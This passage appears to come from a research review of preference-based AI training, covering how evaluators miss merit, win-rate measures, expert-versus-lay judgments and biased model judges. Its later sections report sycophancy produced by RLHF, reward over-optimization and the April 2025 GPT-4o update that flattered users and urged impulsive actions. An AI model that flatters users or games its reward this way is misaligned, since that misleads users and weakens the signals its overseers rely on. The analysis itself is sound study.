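This error is the reverse of the one in the running example, because a tiny minority's favorite beats an output that would do almost everyone some good. A developer who corrected the results of comparisons by always giving more weight to outputs with a few strong supporters would make this error worse.

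The reversal depends on a large mismatch between the candidate pool and the starting model. A developer might create a milder version by training a weak model on comparisons between a stronger model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the pool comes from the starting model itself. But they prove that the distortion can be unlimited, at any $\beta$, if developers pair outputs in a correlated way instead of drawing both independently from the pool. Nash learning's guarantee holds in this case too.

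*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a more favorable assessment of RLHF, a conference paper by Kazusato Oko, Annie Ulichney, Nika Haghtalab and Han Bao titled "Distortion of AI alignment revisited: RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab also co-wrote the earlier paper. The two assessments needn't conflict, because the exponential bound requires an extreme mismatch that a developer may be able to avoid.

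*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximizing average welfare becomes a comparatively simple optimization problem when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The result addresses how to combine individual utilities once we have them, but a developer can't extract each person's preferences from pooled anonymous comparisons.

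### The case for judging models by win rate

If comparisons can't identify average benefit, perhaps developers who have only comparisons should maximize win rate instead. Zhang and Ranganath derive their case for win rate from two requirements. With one prompt, one output and one opposing output, the evaluation must rise whenever evaluators become more likely to prefer the output. With several of any of these, the evaluation must be an average that weights each by how often it occurs. Every case is then an average of the simple ones, so the evaluation has to take the form

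$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ comes from the model under evaluation, $y_0$ comes from its opponent, and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The proof is sound, but it covers only what comparisons can justify. A developer who knows from another source that evaluators miss certain merits therefore has a legitimate reason to use a different measure. The paper itself discusses one example, average reward, which counts as a form of win rate only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

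The choice of opponent is also left open, and it can determine which model looks better, as the candidate pool can determine which output scores higher. If evaluators recognize excellence 55% of the time, a model that writes excellent outputs wins more often than one that writes competent outputs when the opponent is competent, but less often when the opponent's outputs are flawed.

The function $h$ matters as well. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and model A wins 99% of comparisons on one and 40% on the other, while model B wins 70% on both. Model B has the slightly higher ordinary win rate, 70% against 69.5%. But if $h$ converts probabilities into Bradley–Terry points, model A is well ahead, averaging 2.09 against 0.85. Zhang and Ranganath prove that neither choice affects which model is best when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the preferences in the running example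 don't follow it.

Their second requirement also weights prompts by how common they are. If questions about drug doses and party invitations are equally common, they get equal weight, however different the stakes. Whitfill and Slocum's two people would have to accept the same verdict on models A and B, although they have good reasons to want different ones.

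## What evaluators notice and what they miss

The recognition probability has so far been an invented number. To measure it, researchers need a way to tell which output is better without relying on the evaluators' choices. Literature has no such measure, so most studies of it use an author's reputation or expert opinion instead.

### Poems and fiction excerpts

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed people poems by famous poets and poems by ChatGPT. In one experiment, participants guessed who had written each poem. Across 16,340 guesses, they credited the AI poems to humans more often than they did the human poems. In another, 696 people rated poems on 14 traits, including beauty, rhythm and originality. According to a Nature Asia press release, participants who knew nothing about the authors rated the AI poems higher.

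Porter and Machery suggest an explanation close to the running example. AI poems are simpler, so non-experts understand them more easily, and they mistake the complexity of human poems for incoherence, treating a merit as a flaw. This is plausible, but showing that readers who understand a difficult poem rate it higher would take a further experiment. The poets' fame is also a crude measure of quality, although Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, reaches the same ranking by criticizing the poems themselves. Expectations also affected the ratings, since participants who believed an AI had written a poem rated it lower on 13 traits than participants who believed a human had, whoever the real author was.

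Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, came closer to measuring $p$, because they had experts and general readers judge the same kinds of pairs blind. Writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. In each pair, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI excerpt. On writing quality, the odds ratio for the AI text was 0.13 among the MFA-trained readers and 1.82 among the general readers, where a ratio below 1 favors the human writer. (These figures are for chatbots that worked from instructions and examples. Both groups preferred the AI text once the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works.)

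*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a related analysis with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time, and lay judges preferred it 38.7 percentage points less often, or about 44% of the time.

If the experts are right, the human excerpt is the excellent output and 44% is its head-to-head win rate among lay evaluators. It is tempting to conclude that $p$ is 0.44. But that holds only if everyone who misses the merit picks the AI text. If they pick the human text with probability $t$, its win rate is $p+(1-p)t$, and several combinations give 44%:

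| Recognition probability $p$ | Chance $t$ that those who miss the merit pick the human text |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0 | 44% |

So $p$ is at most 0.44 and could be much lower. People who missed the merit must also have leaned toward the AI text, as the effect requires, because the human text would have won at least half the time if they had picked at random. But the calculation assumes the human excerpt was better in every pair, and the experts chose the AI excerpt about one time in six.

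The general readers in the larger study also disagreed with one another. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When choices split almost evenly overall, agreement of 0.08 means that each pair's win rate is typically within about 14 percentage points of the average, so few excerpts win or lose by a wide margin. Either most readers were close to guessing, or they had firm but different tastes. Asking each reader about the same pair twice would help show which, because readers with firm tastes would usually choose the same excerpt again.

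The experts may also have been reacting more to faults in the AI text than to excellence in the human text. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Among MFA-trained readers, the odds of winning on quality were about one seventh as high for a text scored as fully AI as for one scored as fully human. Lay readers showed no such aversion to AI text. Clichés and other stylistic habits accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' preferences. Lay readers may therefore have overrated the AI excerpts rather than underrated the human ones. In the running example, by contrast, evaluators always judge the competent output correctly.

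### Reasons people give for a choice

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also asked judges to explain each choice in two to five sentences. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, often saying that one excerpt was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and syntax. People's explanations of their choices can be unreliable, so these may not accurately reflect what each group noticed.

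Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how unreliable evaluators are in a standard preference-labeling task. Fifty people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of AI responses, then justified each choice on a new page. In 200 trials, four per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and their justifications were as long as those for choices that hadn't been swapped. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

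Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, so a lay judge who mentions flow may have chosen the excerpt for some other reason. It doesn't show that the participants overlooked merit while comparing the responses. They saw both responses when they chose but only one when they justified the choice, so the task tested their memory of a decision. The experiment also had no independent measure of which response was better.

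The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Two in five participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine who had never objected during the task described it afterwards. Perhaps they were being polite or didn't think it was their job to complain. Many of the participants' preferences may also have been weak to begin with. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

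### Missed merit or different taste

Lay readers may simply want different things from a story than experts do. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) start from this hypothesis in *The Reader is the Metric*. They combined five data sets containing 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 readers. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, coherence and changes in emotion, and fitted a separate model to each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mainly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to thematic development, rhetorical variety and the movement of emotion through the story.

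Marco and colleagues conclude that quality depends on how well a story's features match the reader's priorities. If so, lay readers can prefer AI stories and experts can prefer human ones without either group being wrong.

The fitted weights don't show whether readers missed a merit or didn't value it. A reader who notices how a theme develops but doesn't care will give it little weight, and so will a reader who would care but doesn't notice. Each of the five data sets also used only one kind of reader, so the experts and lay readers judged different stories, and some of the difference in weights could come from the stories. The 17 features leave out allusions to other works and the way a narrator frames events, which an untrained reader is most likely to miss.

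We think some of the expert–lay gap in fiction is probably a matter of taste, but existing studies don't show how much. It would help to explain a text's merits to lay readers and ask them to judge it again. Telling them only who wrote it, as Porter and Machery did, mostly tests their attitudes to the author.

### The eyeball kick

Some merits are easy to notice but small. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses the "eyeball kick", a flashy stylistic device that immediately catches the reader's attention. The writer Nostalgebraist borrowed the term from Allen Ginsberg to describe fiction by R1, a Chinese language model from early 2025. In one AI-written example, a woman finds her shadow "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke". The line sounds literary at first, but less so once the reader thinks about what it means.

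An evaluator can notice a literary device such as an image in any sentence. But they can only notice that a story's last scene changes the meaning of its first if they read to the end and remember how it began. The story with the better structure may be much better overall, but someone working quickly through many comparisons is more likely to choose the one with the image.

Repetition causes a further problem, even for evaluators who notice everything. Suppose a device is worth 0.5 the first time a reader encounters it and 0.1 less each time after that. An evaluator who has never seen it is right to prefer the text that contains it. But someone who reads 20 such texts gets an average of −0.45 per text from the device. Training on the evaluator's correct judgment could therefore produce a model that irritates its regular users.

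Astral Codex Ten defines bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks that everyone naturally likes but that grate on people with long exposure to them. Exposure might explain part of the gap between experts and lay readers, because experts have seen these tricks many more times and may be tired of them rather than better at seeing what is good. Researchers could test this by having lay readers read fifty AI excerpts before judging a new pair. If their choices moved toward those of the experts, exposure would explain at least part of the gap.

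The blog also defends the untrained audience. Its author's daughter gets more joy from a song about a train than the author remembers getting from anything, and the author doubts that sophisticated people enjoy their preferred art more. The essay reports no experiment, and its suggestion that R1 learned its tricks from minimally trained raters is a guess. But the objection is a good one, because if most readers enjoy the image and never tire of it, evaluators who choose it are right about what those readers want.

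### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

We might expect professionally trained evaluators to notice more, and in medicine what they miss can do harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,804 blind comparisons of 13 language models' answers to clinical questions, made by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy.

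The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The model that clinicians preferred most often received a failing harmlessness rating (−1 or lower) 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. But the models faced different cases, and only some had to interpret images such as heart tracings, so the researchers caution against comparing the models directly on these rates.

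A fairer test uses about 5,000 comparisons in which the clinician who made the choice also rated both answers. The published rates imply the following breakdown:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Equal ratings | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

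Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the chosen answer was rated no better than the other in 39% to 46% of cases, depending on the criterion. Nearly all of these cases are ties. Clinicians chose the higher-rated answer 93% of the time when the harmlessness ratings differed and 97% of the time when the accuracy ratings differed. So they rarely preferred an answer they considered less safe. Because the scale has only five values, two acceptable answers will often tie on safety, and clinicians then have to choose on other grounds.

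Evaluators choose partly on length and presentation. A statistical model that used length, clarity and completeness predicted their choices slightly better than one that used accuracy and harmlessness, with scores of 0.588 and 0.551 on a measure of fit called pseudo-$R^2$. The researchers call the first group "surface" features, but completeness is often substantive in medicine, since an answer that omits a warning sign is dangerous. The two groups also overlap heavily. Using all the features raises the fit to only 0.731, so accuracy and harmlessness add about 0.14 to the fit of the surface features alone, and the surface features add about 0.18 to the fit of accuracy and harmlessness alone. This is consistent with evaluators being somewhat drawn to presentation, though less than the study's title suggests.

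The study can't reveal merit that the clinicians missed, because the same clinicians chose between the answers and rated their safety. Suppose one answer warns about a rare drug interaction that only 40% of clinicians know about, and the other 60% see the warning as clutter. That 60% would rate the answer lower and choose the other one, so their ratings would agree with their preferences. To detect the error, researchers would need ratings from specialists who knew about the interaction, or data on what happened to patients.

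### When the evaluator is a model

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), by a team from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of whether models can recognize good creative writing. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, from poetry to advertising copy. The team removed responses with serious errors, and 11 trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A score of 2 means competent but predictable, and 3 means creative and fit to publish. The final set has 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The median scores in the English pairs are 3 and 2, so a typical English pair closely resembles the excellent and competent outputs in the running example.

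Four standard reward models, which return only a score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding averaged about 65% across both languages, ranging from 50.3% to 81.8%, with the highest score on the English pairs. General language models with extra reasoning judged no better than those without it, so the best reward model's success may be due more to its particular training than to reasoning.

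If a judge recognizes the merit with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random, its accuracy is $(1+p)/2$. An accuracy of 52.7% then corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.05, and 81.8% to about 0.64. These conversions are rough, because some judges were worse than random on particular kinds of writing. One reward model agreed with the annotators on 61.5% of the Chinese role-playing pairs but only 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs. The poetry figure probably comes from about 11 pairs, though, since nearly all the poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh. Two standard reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The control for length excluded only large differences within a pair, and among the English pairs, the lengths of the preferred responses varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

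A more basic limit is that annotator agreement defines which response is better. WritingPreferenceBench kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favored the same response. If each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing what makes the excellent response good and otherwise favors the competent one, the benchmark would label the competent response as better in about 65% of such pairs, and a reward model that recognized the excellent one would be marked wrong. Because the benchmark tests whether models recognize merit that trained people mostly agree on, it provides little evidence about merit that most of them miss.

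*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) reports similar weaknesses, using 4,729 comparisons, more than half of them judged by experts. Leading language models did little better than chance and were especially poor at comparing human with AI writing. In one case, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and praised its own for clarity and emotional depth. A reward model trained on experts' edits reached 74% accuracy, so the text contains cues that a judge can learn to use.

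Researchers can avoid relying on anyone's taste by testing a quality that a program can check. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used 400 prompts that each set three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They took responses that obeyed all the rules and made them more assertive, verbose or flattering without breaking any rule. They then told four language models to judge only how well each response followed the instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases when they compared two responses directly, but gave equal scores in 85% to 93% when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7.

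The researchers then gave a more assertive tone to responses that broke some of the rules. Judges comparing pairs became much more likely to prefer these to responses that followed every rule, while judges scoring each response separately still ranked them correctly about as often as before. In a further test, the researchers used ordinary questions from MT-Bench, a standard set of conversations, and rewrote the response that a judge had rejected, changing only its style. This reversed about 35% of the verdicts when judges compared responses directly and 9% when they scored them separately.

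These results show that the judges favored surface features. The prompt stated the formatting rules, so there was no hidden merit to miss. The study didn't test human evaluators. Separate scores may be stable partly because a seven-point scale is coarse and can give the same score to responses that differ. Nobody established which MT-Bench responses were better, so a reversed verdict on them shows that style influenced the judge, but not that the new verdict was wrong.

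Distraction could make an excellent output lose even when most evaluators notice its merit. Suppose 60% of evaluators notice why the excellent output is good, but 35% of those who notice still choose the competent one because it sounds more confident. The excellent output then wins only 39% of comparisons.

### How to measure recognition directly

A win rate depends both on how often evaluators notice an answer's merit and on how those who miss it choose. Researchers could separate the two by running the comparison with two groups drawn at random from the same population. One group would compare the six-line proof with the textbook argument. The other would compare the textbook argument with a six-line proof that looks the same as the first but has a real gap where the first uses the lemma.

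Evaluators who can see the merit will choose the real proof and reject the lookalike. Those who can't tell the two apart will choose either one with the same probability $t$. The win rates against the textbook argument are then

$$w_{\text{real}}=p+(1-p)t,\qquad w_{\text{lookalike}}=(1-p)t,$$

and subtracting gives

$$p=w_{\text{real}}-w_{\text{lookalike}}.$$

If the real proof wins 46% of comparisons and the lookalike wins 6%, then $p$ is 0.40 and $t$ is 0.10. The estimate of $p$ would be too low if some people who spotted the gap still chose the lookalike because they liked how short it was. It also depends on the two short proofs differing only in the merit.

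The merit has to be real by some independent standard. A proof checker can confirm that the six-line proof is valid, but not that it is more illuminating than the textbook argument. Merit may be easier to establish for code. Researchers could ask programmers to add the same feature to two working programs and measure how long each takes. They would then know which program was easier to change before asking any evaluator to choose between them.

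An experiment on Welsh poetry comes close to this design. In *Implicit Detection of Poetic Harmony by the Naïve Brain*, Vaughan-Evans, Trefor and colleagues (2016) showed native Welsh speakers sentences whose last word either followed or broke the rules of a traditional verse form. The participants had no particular knowledge of the form, and their judgments of whether a sentence was acceptable didn't distinguish the two kinds. But when the last word followed the rules, their brain activity showed a response typical of detecting a target. The readers seem to have registered the pattern without using it in their judgments. A preference data set would contain only those judgments, which showed almost no recognition of the pattern. However, following the rules of a verse form doesn't by itself make a line better, and these readers judged single sentences instead of choosing between outputs.

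We found no study that measures $p$ for people judging the outputs of language models. The nearest figure is the upper limit of 0.44 for lay readers of fiction, which depends on trusting the experts' taste.

Measuring $p$ should be much easier for AI judges, because researchers can repeat the same comparison as often as they like. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, and for one pair 56% did. Repetition alone gives only a more precise win rate, and a judge that always overlooked the same merit would look perfectly consistent. But adding a lookalike for each better response would let researchers estimate $p$ with the same procedure.

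## What fine-tuned models show

Whitfill and Slocum trained two models on the same pairs of outputs to see what training loses by ignoring margins. One model was trained with DPO and learned only which output won. The other was trained with a version of DPO that uses stated amounts of money, so it learned by how much the output won.

### Training on stated amounts

Five evaluators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of such work, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Arena and an Anthropic data set. For each pair, an evaluator put the better response on top and typed in their willingness to pay for it, which is the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The evaluators reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing.

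Evaluators didn't have to pay the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different. They divided each evaluator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums doesn't count for more. Each training pair had only one evaluator, but on a small set of shared pairs, the evaluators agreed about 67% of the time.

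The paper gives two examples of these values. A proper answer about common data structures was worth 6.34 more than a response that said only "#NAME?". A formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than a chattier one. "#NAME?" is what a spreadsheet displays when it can't read a formula, so the first value probably reflects an accident in data processing rather than a language model's mistake.

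The cardinal version of DPO (CDPO) uses the stated amount $w$ as a target for the gap between the two responses:

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}-w\right)^2.$$

At the start of training, ordinary DPO weights every pair equally. CDPO weights a ten-dollar improvement ten times as heavily as a one-dollar one, and stops widening the gap when it reaches the stated amount.

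The first experiment compared each method's choices with evaluators' overall preferences. People can't easily say which of two language models they prefer when the models differ in thousands of answers, so Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Evaluators judged the answers to each prompt, stated their values, and then chose between the two models. Training adjusted only the weight of each model in a mixture. Across 401 cases, CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time.

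In this simple setting, DPO in effect favors the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO favors the one with the larger total of stated amounts. They disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both choices were counted as right when the evaluator had no overall preference. DPO's score is about what we would expect from counting wins. If the three differences in value are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, the model that wins more prompts has the higher total 84% of the time.

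The experiment may overstate the advantage of CDPO. The same people supplied the amounts and the overall choice, so some may have chosen by adding up their own numbers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

In the second experiment, a reward model stood in for the evaluators, and its scores also served as the true values. Both methods fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model. CDPO received the exact score difference for each pair, while DPO received only the winner. CDPO's final mean reward was 50% higher, on a scale where the starting model scores zero. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The methods performed about equally on pairs with small differences, and CDPO's lead grew with the size of the difference. So margins can help a great deal when they are exact and in the same units as the final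 score, but human evaluators can't supply such margins.

The third experiment used the human amounts in full training. The first five rows below show how often each model favored the response that evaluators preferred, on pairs it hadn't trained on.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
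| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got hardly any more pairs right, but the ones it got right mattered more to the evaluators. It did worse on style. We would expect this if strength of preference helps determine which improvements a model prioritizes.

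The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Guessing would score 50%, so neither method learned much about the pairs as a whole. The style percentages equal six ninths and five ninths, so they may come from very few pairs. The results also vary widely with $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty. With all pairs weighted equally, CDPO led by 65% to 50% at $\beta=0.01$, but both methods scored 34%, well below chance, at $\beta=0.25$. CDPO still led on both weighted measures at all three settings of $\beta$. On three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

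None of these experiments tests what happens when evaluators miss merit, because each treats the evaluator's judgment as correct. An evaluator who mistakenly thinks the six-line proof has a gap would offer money for the textbook proof, and CDPO would learn to provide it. The experiments address trade-offs between prompts, as does Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

A small change to the second experiment would test what happens when evaluators sometimes miss merit. The true reward could include a quality that can be checked automatically, such as whether code stays fast on large inputs. The simulated evaluator would notice this quality with probability $p$ and otherwise mistake the fast program for a faulty one. If the pool contained only fast programs and ordinary working ones, training should make the fast ones rarer when $p$ is below one half and more common when it is above. Adding faulty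 programs to the pool should raise the break-even point, as the Borda calculation predicts. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, though it would need little compute, since Whitfill and Slocum's training runs took about five hours each on a single GPU. It would show whether real training behaves as the theory predicts, but not how often people miss merit.

### Rival explanations for changes in trained models

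Most other evidence is indirect. After preference training, models often agree more readily with users' mistakes and give less varied answers. Evaluators' failure to notice merit could contribute to both changes, but there are at least four other possible causes.

Evaluators may reward surface features such as length or flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links such biases in preference models to artifacts in their training data. Another possible cause is reward over-optimization, in which the language model finds outputs that the reward model overrates and evaluators wouldn't choose. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that RLHF can amplify such errors. The KL-penalized objective can also turn a modest majority preference among evaluators into near unanimity in the model's outputs, whatever the evaluators' reasons.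 The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, may already be bland or agreeable.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missed merit | Evaluators reject the better output, then choose it once they understand its merit |
| Surface bias | The preference disappears when both outputs have the same length, tone and level of agreement |
| Reward over-optimization | The reward keeps rising while new evaluators choose the trained model less often |
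| KL term | Changing the penalty changes the result, with the same comparisons |
| Supervised data | The change appears before preference training begins |

The third row is a useful test because missed merit predicts the opposite. In the running example, the trained model's win rate keeps rising as it replaces excellent outputs with competent ones, so new evaluators from the same population would approve of the change. But these causes can operate together. For example, evaluators' taste for flattery could give agreeable answers a small lead, and a weak KL penalty could then lead the model to flatter almost everyone.

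### Agreement with users' mistakes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. From the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, they show that training makes agreement with a mistake more common exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]>\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

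where the averages run over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. If optimization is light, the group with the higher average reward gains. If it is strong, the few highest-scoring responses matter most.

A reward model that gives truthful corrections a higher average reward than agreement can still produce a sycophantic language model. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a mistake half the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses get 0, but the tenth is unusually charming and gets 3, so agreement averages 0.3. With $\beta=2$, training reduces agreement to 45%, but with $\beta=1$ agreement rises to 52%, and with $\beta=0.5$ it reaches 85%.

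The gap in average reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap's sign depends on the average lead, in Bradley–Terry points, that these comparisons imply. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose one agreeing response wins 60% of the time against nine of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth. Its average lead is −0.09 points, so light training would make agreement slightly rarer.

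Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

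The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward models had favored it and fell on the others. The version trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before preference training. This is good evidence that biased rewards lead to biased behavior. But the reward models favored correction on most questions, so they hadn't learned a general rule that agreement is good.

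The experiment starts from finished reward models, so it can't show why they sometimes favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might. A supportive answer may feel kinder, even to an evaluator who knows it is false, which is surface bias. The evaluator may also share the user's misconception and mistake a correct answer for a wrong one. That would be missed merit, and $p$ would then be at most the share of evaluators who know the fact. A reward model could also get the fact wrong by itself, even if it learned from evaluators who knew it.

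Researchers could separate the first two reasons by having evaluators compare a response that corrects the user with one that agrees, before and after seeing a verified answer. Evaluators who switch to the correction had missed its merit, and any who still choose agreement are rewarding something else. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that evaluators tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs even after researchers control for truthfulness, which suggests that missed merit is not the whole explanation.

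They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the people who write the prompts judge the responses. This would be worth testing, but the test wouldn't show whether judges prefer sycophantic responses because they hold the false belief or because they enjoy the agreement, since people who write mistaken prompts do both.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it began to withdraw on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

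Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, although none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

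Users seem to have rewarded something they noticed and enjoyed, which fits surface bias better than overlooked excellence. The experts did pick up on a problem that the user data had not revealed, but they couldn't say exactly what it was.

They may also have missed the value of franker answers, especially where the benefit would come later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking the same users to judge the same answers again several weeks later would help test this. If they still preferred the flattering answers after seeing how the advice turned out, a failure to notice the franker answers' merit would be a poor explanation for their preference.

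The simplest form of reward over-optimization predicts that real users would dislike the new model, and at first they didn't. But the A/B test was a weak check on this prediction. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so we would expect the model to do well. The episode shows the danger of relying on immediate approval, but it provides little evidence about pairwise comparison because users give these ratings to one response at a time.

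### Loss of variety

The second change, a loss of diversity, is easier to measure. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of it to typicality bias, a tendency of evaluators to prefer familiar text. The paper reports the diversity of responses from Tulu 3, an open family of models with a saved version from each stage of training. On a scale where 100% means that responses are as different in meaning as possible, the base model scored 22.5% and the model after DPO scored 5.3%. When the researchers asked the DPO model for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response, it scored about 15%, which suggests that training had made the alternatives rare without removing them.

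To test for typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct, and checked whether the annotators rated the more predictable response as more helpful. They measured predictability with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A response one standard deviation more predictable than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than one that was one standard deviation less predictable.

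Zhang and colleagues then model the reward as true value plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, which they estimate at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

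When several responses are equally good, training raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than one, which shifts probability toward the most likely one. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. If the model originally produced two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, it would produce them 94% and 6% of the time after training.

That example overstates the effect because the estimate of $\alpha$ measures typicality by the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the sum over all tokens in the response. For a 200-token response, the same bias gives an exponent of only about 1.03. Typicality bias could still matter a lot for very short answers, but at this strength and this $\beta$, it looks too weak to explain by itself why longer responses become so similar.

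The test also doesn't rule out ordinary differences in quality. Responses with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, and clear text may be more predictable. The test doesn't cover correct responses that annotators rated incorrect, because the pairs were matched on the annotators' own ratings.

Typicality bias and missed merit both put unusual outputs at a disadvantage, but explaining those outputs to evaluators should affect the two differently. Typicality bias lowers the win rate of unusual outputs whether or not they are good, and should persist after evaluators understand the outputs. If evaluators are missing merit, explaining what makes an unusual proof good should make them more likely to choose it, but explaining an unusual proof with no special merit should not.

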